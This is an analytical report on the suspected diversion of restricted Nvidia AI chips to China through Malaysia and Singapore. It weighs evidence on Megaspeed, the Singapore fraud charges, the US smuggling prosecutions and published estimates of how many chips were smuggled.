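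There is little sign of large purchases in 2023. Megaspeed ended the year with only $5.7 million in cash, and Speedmatrix did not exist yet. The steady shipments started in late June 2024 and reached about $1 billion within three months. Another $1 billion or so followed over the next nine months, part of it before the end of 2024.

Megaspeed thus brought between $1 billion and $2 billion of Nvidia equipment into Malaysia in 2024. The lower end is more likely if Bloomberg is right that most purchases took place in the spring of 2025. At Bloomberg's average of about $34,000 per chip, including its share of the rest of the server, that is roughly 30,000 to 60,000 chips. It is unclear how much went to Indonesia that year. More than half of all the chips Megaspeed imported were Blackwells, and nearly all of them must have arrived after 2024, because Nvidia began shipping them only around the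 end of that year.

### Boxes in Johor

In September 2024 a BIS official visited a data center at Sedenak Tech Park in Johor because the volume of Megaspeed's purchases had raised suspicions. Some of the Nvidia equipment there was still in boxes, three people familiar with the inspection told The New York Times. This concerned officials because some companies show inspectors the goods and later ship them elsewhere. The officials suspected that some chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. They passed their concerns to the Singaporean and Malaysian authorities and to Nvidia.

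Equipment still in boxes is weak evidence of diversion in this case, because few companies could have installed so much in three months. Megaspeed had bought about $1 billion of equipment since June. Running all of it would take about 25 to 55 megawatts, between a tenth and a fifth of the power that all of Malaysia's data centers drew that September.

If inspectors had recorded the serial numbers of the boxed servers and looked for the same machines on a later visit, they could have distinguished a delay from a diversion. It is not publicly known whether they did either. The government's chronology of the case does not include the September visit, so the account of that visit depends on the three unnamed people.

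### More chips than Nvidia saw running

Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports, which included more than 68,000 Blackwell chips, with what Nvidia's employees had seen on their visits to Megaspeed's data centers. They had seen only a few thousand Blackwell chips there, according to inventory details that Cryptopolitan says someone shared with US officials. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the number of chips in storage matched the number missing from the data centers.

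Megaspeed's known data center space also seems too small for all 136,000 chips. Its largest site by far was at Bridge Data Centres in Malaysia, where it had 68.4 megawatts, according to Free Malaysia Today. That is enough for about 55,000 chips at the power use of H100 servers, and Blackwell chips need more power. All 136,000 would need at least 170 megawatts. However, Nvidia did see large quantities of servers at Bridge in the fall of 2025.

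The most likely innocent explanation is that Megaspeed hurried to buy chips before the May 15 deadline and stored those it couldn't yet install. Most of the Blackwell chips arrived around that time, when many data halls in Johor were still under construction. Storing them would have been expensive, since stored chips earn no rent and lose value as newer models come out, but the company had reason to fear that it couldn't buy them after May 15.

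Nvidia's public statements became slightly more cautious. In mid-November 2025 it said that the chips were "where they are supposed to be." A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products its partners had sent. If that meant 95%, nearly 7,000 chips would be unaccounted for.

In 2024, Megaspeed showed investors a Mandarin presentation that described a very large cluster in "a specific area" without naming it. Cryptopolitan also mentions a Chinese company with the same branding that advertised jobs near a site in Shanghai for people to work on restricted Nvidia chips. The cluster might have been in China, but the job advertisements are ambiguous because a Chinese company could also employ engineers in Shanghai to operate servers in Malaysia remotely.

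The comparison between imports and data centers mostly concerns chips that arrived in 2025. The published evidence of a shortfall is much weaker for the 30,000 to 60,000 chips from 2024. Megaspeed's site at Bridge alone would eventually have had room for most or all of them.

Bridge gave its lenders no reason for replacing Megaspeed with Zenlayer in February 2026, and Nvidia declined to say whether it knew of the change or had visited recently. Bridge was seeking new loans at the time and could benefit from dropping a tenant under US investigation, so the change does not show that Bridge had found anything missing. The change also made the servers harder for outsiders to trace, since they may have moved.

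### Alibaba's rentals and deposits

Megaspeed rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba at many of its sites in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg. Nanos, Nishball and Patel call Alibaba the company's primary customer in *MegaSpeed*, a short review for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They could not get access to any Megaspeed cloud service for testing, as one would expect if a few large customers had reserved most of the capacity. Nvidia described Megaspeed to The New York Times as "a small commercial cloud," which is hard to reconcile with its position as the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

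Such rentals were generally lawful in 2024 and 2025 if the chips stayed outside China. The harder question is whether Alibaba only rented the servers or in effect paid for them.

On December 1, 2026, Reuters published findings from internal Megaspeed records it had obtained. Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to US controls on China, including deals with an Alibaba subsidiary, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The records cover 110 contracts that Megaspeed approved in 2024 and 2025, according to The News International's *Megaspeed’s $13 billion Nvidia deals expose links to Alibaba and Inspur* (2026).

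According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), the $13.3 billion adds up purchases, deposits, loans and linked transactions. It therefore does not measure the value of the chips that Megaspeed received. It could count the same servers several times, and some of the hardware may never have arrived. About $300 million of it is cloud service agreements between Megaspeed's own Singaporean and Malaysian companies.

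The Alibaba subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, had agreements with Megaspeed for Blackwell systems and for computing capacity through 2028. It also had $3.6 billion in refundable deposits, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*. Another entry is an $804 million order for GB300 systems, a later Blackwell model, from a supplier with links to Inspur.

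The deposits may explain how a company with $5.7 million in cash could import chips worth about 800 times as much, which reporters had been unable to establish in 2025. If Apex paid $3.6 billion in advance, its money could have covered more than three-quarters of the imports that Bloomberg counted. Large customers sometimes pay deposits so that a supplier can build capacity for them, and doing so does not make them owners of the equipment. But if one customer provides most of the money and reserves the capacity for years, the supplier takes on little of an owner's risk.

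The arrangement's legality depends on whether Apex, which has a Chinese parent, only rented computing time or received the servers. An agreement "for Blackwell systems" could mean either. Blackwell systems were barely available before 2025, so the records are better evidence about that year than about 2024.

### The US investigation

US officials rarely discuss open investigations, but in November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments published a chronology in their *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (US Department of Justice, 2026). They did so after reports about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and Alice Huang had turned Megaspeed into a political issue.

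Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers did an end-use check at the company and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

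Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that US authorities had asked for records about Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). That request and the warning that reportedly followed the September inspection gave Nvidia reason to be careful about Megaspeed for at least several months before June 2025. Most of the purchases took place during that time.

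The June 2025 check took place in Singapore, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Megaspeed's servers were in Malaysia and Indonesia. Agents in Singapore could question managers and look at documents, but they could not confirm from an office there that tens of thousands of chips were in Johor. The departments did not disclose the results of the check.

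In October 2025, Nvidia confirmed to The New York Times that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months, but did not explain why. Nvidia had stopped selling to the company four months earlier, under its "no sell" decision. That decision is consistent with Nvidia's statement that it had found no diversion, because a seller can drop a customer as a precaution. Cryptopolitan reported that another batch of Blackwell chips reached Megaspeed in November 2025. They may have come from an earlier order or from a server maker's stock.

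Commerce's actions after June 2025 are disputed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not putting Megaspeed on the Entity List and said other departments had been pushing for the listing, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). President Trump defended Lutnick as careful not to upset China. Senator Maria Cantwell also challenged the department's handling of the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

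The joint statement was partly a reply to such criticism. The departments said they wanted to correct "inaccurate information" in public reporting, but didn't specify which reports were wrong. Officials and others familiar with the companies had described the Commerce inquiry as active in October 2025, which is evidence against a complete halt. If the Justice Department had taken the lead, Commerce would be less visible even though the investigation continued. But that would not explain the delay in the listing, because BIS can put a company on the Entity List without criminal charges.

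The joint statement mentions seventeen defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration but does not say that any of them worked for Megaspeed. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) found no report of criminal charges against the company as of November 24.

### The Entity List rule

On November 23, 2026, BIS filed a rule adding seven companies to the Entity List. The three in Singapore are Megaspeed International, Apex Enterprise Solutions and Swiftdata. The rule lists Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, and Megaspeed (Thailand) under Thailand. BIS will review license applications for sales to any of them with a presumption of denial.

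BIS listed the entities because of a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in the diversion of advanced chips. It did not state that any of them had diverted chips, and it did not identify any chips or sites. A committee of several departments makes such decisions to prevent future harm, so it does not need the proof a criminal court requires. The listing does not establish what happened to any server in 2024, and it does not make purchases from that year retroactively unlawful.

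The rule lists PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia without explanation, although "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company and this is almost certainly Megaspeed's Indonesian unit. BIS generally lists companies by country according to the addresses it has for them. The unit may have used a Malaysian address, or BIS may have made a mistake, so the entry is not evidence that the unit's chips were in Malaysia.

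MSFusion has received less attention than Speedmatrix. A company of that name paid $62.3 million for land in Johor for a data center, according to w.media. If it is the same company, the group may have planned to build its own data center as well as leasing halls.

Some critics doubted that the rule would work because it leaves out a footnote that BIS has often used to clarify that a listing covers foreign-made goods with US technology. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the government could block sales of AI chips without the footnote, ChinaTechNews.com reported. BIS replied that exports of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed were now unlawful even if the chips came from outside the United States, because existing rules cover them. Shilov (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, saw a possible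 gap for less powerful chips. The dispute affects only future sales.

Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted advanced chips subject to US restrictions and that it would pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights and reputation, according to Bot Mutiny. This denial leaves open whether Apex rented chips from Megaspeed, which would generally be legal.

### Singapore, Malaysia and Megaspeed's reply

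Singaporean police confirmed in 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed for possible breaches of local law, but did not say which laws. They detained Huang for questioning and restricted her travel, but by December 2025 she was no longer in custody. By November 2026 the police had found no offense, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). But they had warned Huang and barred her from returning to Singapore, and investigations were continuing. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore did not want companies to use it to get around US export controls.

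An absence of offenses in Singapore is weak evidence that the chips stayed in Malaysia. The servers did not have to pass through Singapore, and a sale from Malaysia to China could violate US rules without violating Singapore's.

Malaysia is better placed to find out because the goods crossed its border. In December 2025 its trade ministry said there was no clear evidence of violations so far. Eleven months later it was working with customs to determine whether anyone had re-exported the chips Speedmatrix had imported, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). The ministry added that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. Customs officers can compare Speedmatrix's imports with export declarations, but they have no export permits to check for 2024.

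Megaspeed says that it complies with US and local laws, that it cooperated with US inspections, and that Huang left in August 2025. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

A count of the chips would be valuable if the lawyers matched each chip's serial number against the sellers' records and published the result. The total alone would be less convincing, because a company could replace missing chips with others of the same model. The lawyers work for Megaspeed, which can decide how much of their report to release.

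### What is known about each route

Remote access is the best established of the three routes. Bloomberg, SemiAnalysis and Megaspeed's own human resources manager all described Chinese customers, and the Reuters records tie an Alibaba subsidiary to long-term agreements for capacity. This evidence leaves little doubt that Megaspeed's main business was letting Chinese companies use chips outside China. It is less certain how much of this had begun by the end of 2024, when some of the equipment had been in Malaysia for only a few months.

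The evidence for a purchase through a front company is substantial but legally inconclusive. Megaspeed came from a Chinese company with state owners, passed to a Singaporean owner in the month that Chinese ownership began to matter, and apparently had most of its directors in China. Investigators would still have to show that its headquarters or ultimate parent was Chinese, or that an agreement with Apex amounted to a transfer of servers. They would also have to show that the sellers knew about it. Prosecutors can demand payment records and the directors' communications, which could settle these points.

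Physical diversion to China remains a suspicion. The boxes in Johor and the gap between imports and running chips justify investigation, but both have plausible ordinary explanations. No public serial number, freight document or witness account places a Megaspeed server in China. This does not clear the company, because outsiders have never seen a complete count of its chips. For now, the evidence of large-scale Chinese use of chips in Southeast Asia is much stronger than the evidence of smuggling from there.

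## Court cases over servers shipped through Malaysia

Prosecutors in Singapore and the United States have brought charges over AI hardware that passed through Malaysia in 2023 and 2024. The largest case, in Singapore, involves transactions worth about $390 million. The defendants are accused of making false statements to the companies that sold the servers, and the authorities have not said where the machines ended up. The US cases concern exports to China in much smaller quantities. In the US case with the clearest figures, prosecutors allege that 400 chips reached China through Malaysia.

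### The Singapore fraud charges

On February 26, 2025, Singapore's police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The next day prosecutors charged three of them. Alan Wei Zhaolun was chief executive of Aperia, a group of technology companies, and Aaron Woon Guo Jie was its head of sales. Li Ming, a Chinese citizen, controlled a separate company, Luxuriate Your Life.

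In March, prosecutors told a court that the case involved $390 million of transactions, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). They attributed about $250 million to Wei and Woon and $140 million to Li, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Up to 1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*.

In April 2026 prosecutors charged Jenny Lim, Aperia's chief financial officer, with conspiring to deceive Dell, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). In July they added more charges and also prosecuted three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life, the first companies to be prosecuted in the case.

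The fullest official account of the allegations is the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). Between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Lim allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that one of the Aperia companies would be the end user of the servers it was buying. Li allegedly deceived Supermicro twice in November 2023 by saying that he worked for Luxuriate Your Life and that the company would hold the servers and lease them to others. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or any of the three server makers of wrongdoing, according to The Edge Singapore.

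### Why the charges do not depend on China

The offense, fraud by false representation under Section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code, carries up to 20 years in prison. Home Affairs Minister K. Shanmugam explained it as making false statements to get someone to do something they would not otherwise have done, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025).

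The central issue in the Aperia case is whether the accused dishonestly told a supplier that an Aperia company would use the servers. That statement would be false if the real user were any other company, whether in Malaysia or China. Prosecutors therefore don't have to show that the servers left Malaysia, or even that they contained restricted chips.

Unlike a fraud case in Singapore, an American export case requires prosecutors to establish what the item was and where it was going. The offense is the unlicensed export or reexport of a controlled item, as a US Department of Justice charging document sets out. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). It can still bring fraud charges against companies that may have evaded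 US rules.

The suppliers probably asked about end users because of export controls. According to techpartner.news' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*, the March 2025 charge sheets referred to a promise not to transfer the servers to anyone "other than the authorised ultimate consignee of end users." Sellers use this kind of language in export paperwork. The alleged deception also began in the month the headquarters rule took effect, when it began to matter whether a user in Malaysia was Chinese-owned.

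A false end-user statement can also hide an ordinary resale. A supplier may give better prices or earlier delivery to companies that will run the servers themselves, and a reseller might lie to get those terms.

Shanmugam also described a second possible deception, in which customs documents and other declarations to Singapore's own agencies misstated the servers' ultimate destination. To prove that, prosecutors would need to know where the servers went after Malaysia. The fraud charges that police have described concern statements to suppliers and are easier to prove without evidence from other countries.

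### The unknown destination

Shanmugam told reporters in March 2025 that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia. He said "we do not know for certain at this point" whether they went any further. There was some basis for assuming they had, he said, but he did not want to speculate. He did not know the exact number of servers and said only that they "may contain" Nvidia chips. Singapore had asked the United States and Malaysia for information.

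Twenty months later, the Ministry of Home Affairs still named no final destination. It said Supermicro had given Singapore's investigators only limited cooperation. Singapore had raised this with US authorities in July 2025 and several times from September, but had received little help. The ministry was describing a wider investigation that also covers Megaspeed, so it is unclear how much the limited cooperation affects the charges against the Aperia executives and Li. But Supermicro's correspondence would be useful evidence in their cases too, because prosecutors say some of the false statements went to the company.

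Malaysia also began investigating whether anyone had broken its laws (Jaiswal, 2025, *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations under US pressure, FT reports*). Its customs service should have import records for the servers, but is less likely to have good records of any onward shipment, because exporters needed no permit at the time.

### Press reports about DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free AI assistant that competed with leading American ones. US officials began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through third parties in Singapore. The Singapore arrests came a few weeks later. The broadcaster CNA reported that they were linked to shipments of Nvidia chips to China, according to The Star's *Singapore arrests three in case linked to Nvidia server fraud* (2025). Other Singaporean media named DeepSeek as a possible recipient.

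The police mentioned neither China nor DeepSeek when they announced the charges. When a reporter asked Shanmugam whether any chips had gone to China, and in particular to DeepSeek, he answered that the servers were known to have gone to Malaysia. He also said that the investigation was independent of the American one and had begun with an anonymous tip that did not come from any government. Gao and Hawkins (2025), in *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*, noted that he did not connect the case to any Chinese buyer.

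The published link to DeepSeek therefore rests mostly on timing, and the dates of the alleged fraud are inconclusive. Servers bought in late 2023 or early 2024 could have helped to train DeepSeek's models, but the alleged deception continued until February 2025, after DeepSeek released its assistant.

Later coverage sometimes treats the Chinese destination as part of the charges. For example, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (Hess, 2026) describes an alleged scheme to obtain the servers and reroute them to China. The police statements about the charges contain no such allegation.

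### The charges over 917 servers

In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two more companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. The Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026) places the charges in the same case. The two companies are connected to it because they allegedly obtained 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026).

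These are money laundering charges. Under Singaporean law, acquiring the proceeds of someone else's crime can be an offense, and the alleged proceeds here are the servers. Police said that Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers came from Aperia International's fraud, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Shi, who was Superphi's director and NJ Global's chief operating officer, faces 41 counts for allegedly consenting to the two companies' offenses. If the court finds that Aperia committed no fraud, these charges should fail too, because the servers would not be proceeds of that fraud.

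Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* called the machines "917 smuggled servers" in its headline. That goes beyond the charges, which concern sales by one Singaporean company to two others. Police have not said which chips the servers contained or where Superphi and NJ Global sent them.

If each of the 917 servers in the charges held the usual eight accelerators, they held 7,336 chips in total, which would draw about 9 megawatts. If these servers account for the transactions that prosecutors valued at $250 million, their average price was about $273,000. That is between the values of the two shipments that Malaysian customs seized in 2026 and far above the price of an ordinary server. The price suggests that these were AI servers, although prosecutors have not said that the 917 servers and the $250 million refer to the same sales.

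Proof of the sales would be good evidence that Aperia was not the end user of those 917 machines. It would be much weaker evidence that the end user was Chinese, because the known chain of buyers ends with two more companies in Singapore.

*Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports that Wei is accused of putting more than S$38 million (about US$29 million) in criminal proceeds toward a house in 2024. Another S$3.2 million allegedly reached his bank accounts, bringing the total to about 13% of the $250 million. A payout of that size to one executive suggests that Aperia's customers paid well above its costs. Buyers who could not get the chips lawfully would pay such a premium, but lawful buyers may have paid it too while H100s were in short supply.

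### The defense and the state of the case

Wei pleaded not guilty in July 2026, according to Hess. His lawyers told Alkhatib that he and the three Aperia companies would contest all the charges. They described the sales as commercial transactions with suppliers and customers in the United States and elsewhere, involving the rules of several jurisdictions. They also asked the authorities to consider the "regulatory flux" at the time. US rules did change during the period, but that alone would not explain a false statement about who would use a server.

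Aperia was one of Nvidia's official partners in Singapore, and its data center business had expanded to Malaysia, according to The Edge Singapore. It could plausibly have planned to run some of the servers itself. A company that buys a server for its own use and later sells it has not necessarily lied to the supplier, so much will depend on what the executives knew when they placed each order. Repeated sales to the same two customers over ten months would make a change of plan harder to believe.

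Wei, Woon and Lim each face eight fraud charges. Wei also faces three money laundering charges, and Woon and Lim face one each. Li faces two fraud charges and three others, including one for carrying on his company's business for a fraudulent purpose. The court scheduled pre-trial conferences for Wei and the Aperia companies in August 2026, and Shi and his two companies are due back in court on January 4, 2027. The Ministry of Home Affairs' November 2026 summary of the case listed charges but no convictions.

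### The Florida case

In November 2025, US prosecutors announced that they had charged two American citizens, Hon Ning Ho and Brian Curtis Raymond, and two Chinese citizens with money laundering and conspiring to violate the export control law, according to CBS News. The four men allegedly worked together from September 2023 to November 2025 to export Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, according to the US Department of Justice's *US citizens and Chinese nationals arrested*. Prosecutors say Raymond's electronics company in Alabama supplied chips and a Florida company, Janford Realtor, bought them. Despite its name, Janford Realtor never took part in any real estate deals.

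Prosecutors described four exports or attempted exports. In the first two, 400 A100 chips that the men sent through Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025 allegedly reached China, according to Shepparton News. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved sending ten Hewlett-Packard supercomputers with H100 chips, and 50 separate H200 chips, a newer model, through Thailand.

Four hundred A100s would fill 50 servers, about a twentieth of the number in the latest Singapore charges. The men allegedly received nearly $4 million from China to finance the scheme, or about $10,000 per A100 if the money paid for nothing else. It may also have covered the failed shipments.

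The Malaysian shipments needed a license only because the exporters allegedly knew that the chips were going on to China, so prosecutors need evidence of what the men knew to win the case. Prosecutors allege that the men made fake contracts, falsified paperwork and misled US authorities. Together with money from China, such conduct would be strong evidence that the Malaysian destination was false, and much more direct evidence of physical diversion than anything in the Singapore case.

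### ALX Solutions

In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two Chinese citizens in California, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, with exporting restricted chips without a license. Their company, ALX Solutions, was founded in 2022, shortly after the first US chip rule. It sent more than 20 shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, according to The Sun Malaysia's summary of an affidavit filed with the charges. The alleged exports to China ran from October 2022 to July 2025.

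The chips included H100s and RTX 4090s, and neither the company nor the two defendants had applied for a license, according to Manufacturing Digital's *Two Charged With Exporting NVIDIA AI Chips to China*. Payments came through companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese nationals accused of bypassing US export controls on AI chips*. Reports give the value only as "millions of dollars" and do not include the total number of chips.

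Freight forwarders arrange transport for other companies and have little use for AI chips themselves, so the Singaporean and Malaysian addresses were probably not the final destinations. The payments suggest that the buyers were Chinese. This is good circumstantial evidence of diversion, but weaker than a record of the chips arriving in China.

The case also provides little evidence of how much went through Malaysia in 2023 and 2024, because the reports combine shipments to Malaysia and Singapore and cover almost three years. The chip controls also changed during that time. They covered the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that can also run AI models, only from the second rule onward, so earlier shipments of the card to China would generally not have violated them.

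In a much larger US case, prosecutors accuse a co-founder of Supermicro of helping to divert servers. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports that this case involves a company in Thailand rather than Malaysia.

### What a charge, a plea and a conviction prove

The California case began with a criminal complaint, in which a federal agent swears to facts and a judge decides whether they establish probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial. The Florida charges came in an indictment, which requires a grand jury to find probable cause after hearing mainly the prosecution's side. Singapore has no grand juries, so the charges there reflect the prosecutors' judgment of the evidence.

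A charge is an allegation until the defense has challenged the evidence, but it still deserves more weight than most press reports based on unnamed sources. Investigators can obtain bank records and seize phones. Singapore's police had seized 42 phones, computers and other devices by early March 2025. Prosecutors also know they will have to defend their account in court.

A guilty plea is stronger evidence than a charge because the defendant admits the offense, often with an agreed statement of facts that may identify the chips, the route and the buyer. However, the two sides negotiate that statement, and a defendant may admit only some of the original allegations in return for a lighter sentence. A plea also does not prove the case against anyone else.

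A conviction at trial means that prosecutors proved every element of the offense beyond reasonable doubt, but not necessarily every detail they alleged. Conspiracy is an agreement to break the law, so a jury can convict even if the chips never arrived. A conspiracy conviction in Florida would not by itself prove that all 400 A100s reached China, although the trial evidence might.

If the Singapore court convicts Wei of fraud, it will have found that he took part in deceiving a supplier, but it could do so without deciding where any of the servers went. An acquittal wouldn't show whether the servers reached China either, because the accused might have told the suppliers the truth as they knew it and a later buyer might have exported the servers.

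### How much hardware the cases cover

| | Singapore | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main allegation | Deceiving server suppliers about the end user | Conspiring to export chips to China without a license | Exporting chips to China without a license |
| Hardware | 917 servers in the latest charges, chips not named | 400 A100s through Malaysia | H100s and RTX 4090s, number not reported |
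| Value | About $390 million in transactions | Nearly $4 million received from China | Millions of dollars |
| Alleged route | Singapore to Malaysia, then unknown | United States to Malaysia to China | United States to Singapore and Malaysia to China |
| Dates | November 2023 to February 2025 | October 2024 to January 2025 for the Malaysian shipments | October 2022 to July 2025 |
| Evidence of Chinese buyers | None made public | Money from China, allegedly false contracts and paperwork | Payments through Hong Kong and mainland companies |
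| Type of case | Charges, which Wei and the Aperia companies contest | Indictment, November 2025 | Complaint, August 2025 |

The $390 million case involves the most hardware but has the least public evidence about China. At the server prices in the two Malaysian seizures, that sum would buy about 970 to 2,170 servers, with 7,700 to 17,300 accelerators. This is about 8% of the number of accelerators that Taiwan's 2024 shipments to Malaysia could have contained. However, the Taiwanese total may not include these servers, because they passed through Singapore. Taiwan may have recorded them as exports to Singapore or the United States, if it recorded them at all.

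The Florida and California cases are the strongest public evidence that people used Malaysia to ship restricted chips to China during this period, but they show very little about the scale. Four hundred A100s are too few to affect any national trade figure, and the California shipments cannot be broken down by country or year. Investigators also find cases through tips, suspicious paperwork and smugglers' mistakes, so the known cases are not a representative sample.

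Data centers play only a small part in these cases. In Florida and California, the chips allegedly went through intermediaries and freight companies. In Singapore, data centers were mainly the stated reason for buying the servers. Aperia had a cloud business, and Li allegedly claimed that his company would lease out its machines. By late 2023, so many companies in the region were setting up as chip rental businesses that a supplier would have had little reason to find such an order strange.

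The three cases suggest a method of diversion in which the chips never reach a data center. This is simpler than removing servers from a working data center in Malaysia and sending them to China, the kind of diversion US officials suspected when they found Megaspeed's unopened boxes in Johor. None of the cases includes an allegation of that kind. If the cases are typical, counting the servers in Johor's data halls would miss most physical diversion.

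None of the cases names Indonesia as a stop, either. The best-documented Chinese use of chips there was under INF Tech's rental contract with Indosat, which lawyers considered legal, so prosecutors had no obvious reason to act. Singapore's investigation began with one anonymous tip, so investigators may have missed any smuggling through Indonesia, or there may have been little of it.

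## Estimates of how many chips reached China

Researchers estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 to 170,000 AI chips, worth several billion dollars, into China in 2024. These estimates are uncertain because they come from multiplying poorly known inputs. Shipment records that name the chips account for only about $13 million over three years, but that total excludes shipments whose papers do not mention a restricted chip.

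### The CNAS estimate for 2024

In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, forecast that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried (CNAS 2023). Its two researchers saw an even chance that the number for 2024 would exceed 12,500. Journalists later found brokers who sold hundreds or thousands of chips at a time. In June 2025, the same researchers estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist 2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. Their median was about 140,000, eleven times their earlier figure.

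The method is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, combines the values into a total, and repeats this many times. The middle of those totals is the central estimate, and their spread reflects the uncertainty in the inputs, but not the possibility that the ranges themselves are wrong.

Most of the estimate depends on dealers inside China. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that about 70 of them were openly advertising restricted Nvidia chips, and it verified 25. Grunewald and Fist assumed there were 38 to 150 dealers, roughly half to double the 70 reported, each selling an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 dealers and 130 chips a month per dealer. Together they give about 117,000 chips a year, which is most of the published median.

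The sales figure is the weakest part of the estimate. News reports suggested that dealers sold an average of only about 200 chips a year each, so 75 dealers would sell 15,000. The rest of the estimate comes from allowing for much bigger sellers. That allowance was reasonable, since reporters had described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, but nobody knows how many dealers work on that scale.

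The model also includes a second route, through cloud companies that serve as fronts. It assumes one to ten of these companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40% to 99% of them on to China. To set the number of companies, the researchers counted local cloud providers in Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, but not in Malaysia. They gave a 75% chance that only the dealer route was in use, a 20% chance that both routes were, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. They warned that they had concentrated on how smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated its difficulties.

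They are less cautious elsewhere in the paper, where they write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, although under their model that is only more likely than not. They also treat Singapore's 18% share of Nvidia's revenue as a sign of chips bound for China, but that share reflects where Nvidia sends invoices. The Singapore figure is not an input to their model.

As a further check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for restricted chips and servers. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. However, they had stock figures from only one site and expected some listings to be fake or to offer counterfeits, so the listings are better evidence that a market exists than of its size.

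### Later estimates from Epoch AI and ChinaTalk

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) combines two calculations, one starting with chips leaving the lawful supply chain and the other with sales inside China. Both use H100-equivalents, a unit that counts a faster chip as several H100s.

For the first calculation, Epoch AI listed twelve cases from indictments and news reports, involving about 157,000 diverted or missing chips. It reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. The increase has the largest effect on the estimate. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of all smuggling had been detected, with a range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. If 100,000 smuggled chips are known, the true total is 1 million at a detection rate of 10% but only 125,000 at 80%. The one-quarter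 figure draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

This calculation gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. The resale calculation, which largely follows the CNAS model of dealers and their sales, gave about 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two into a median of 660,000 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It acknowledged that its way of averaging the results raises the median and narrows the range. The narrower range would be justified if the two calculations were independent, but five cases appear in both.

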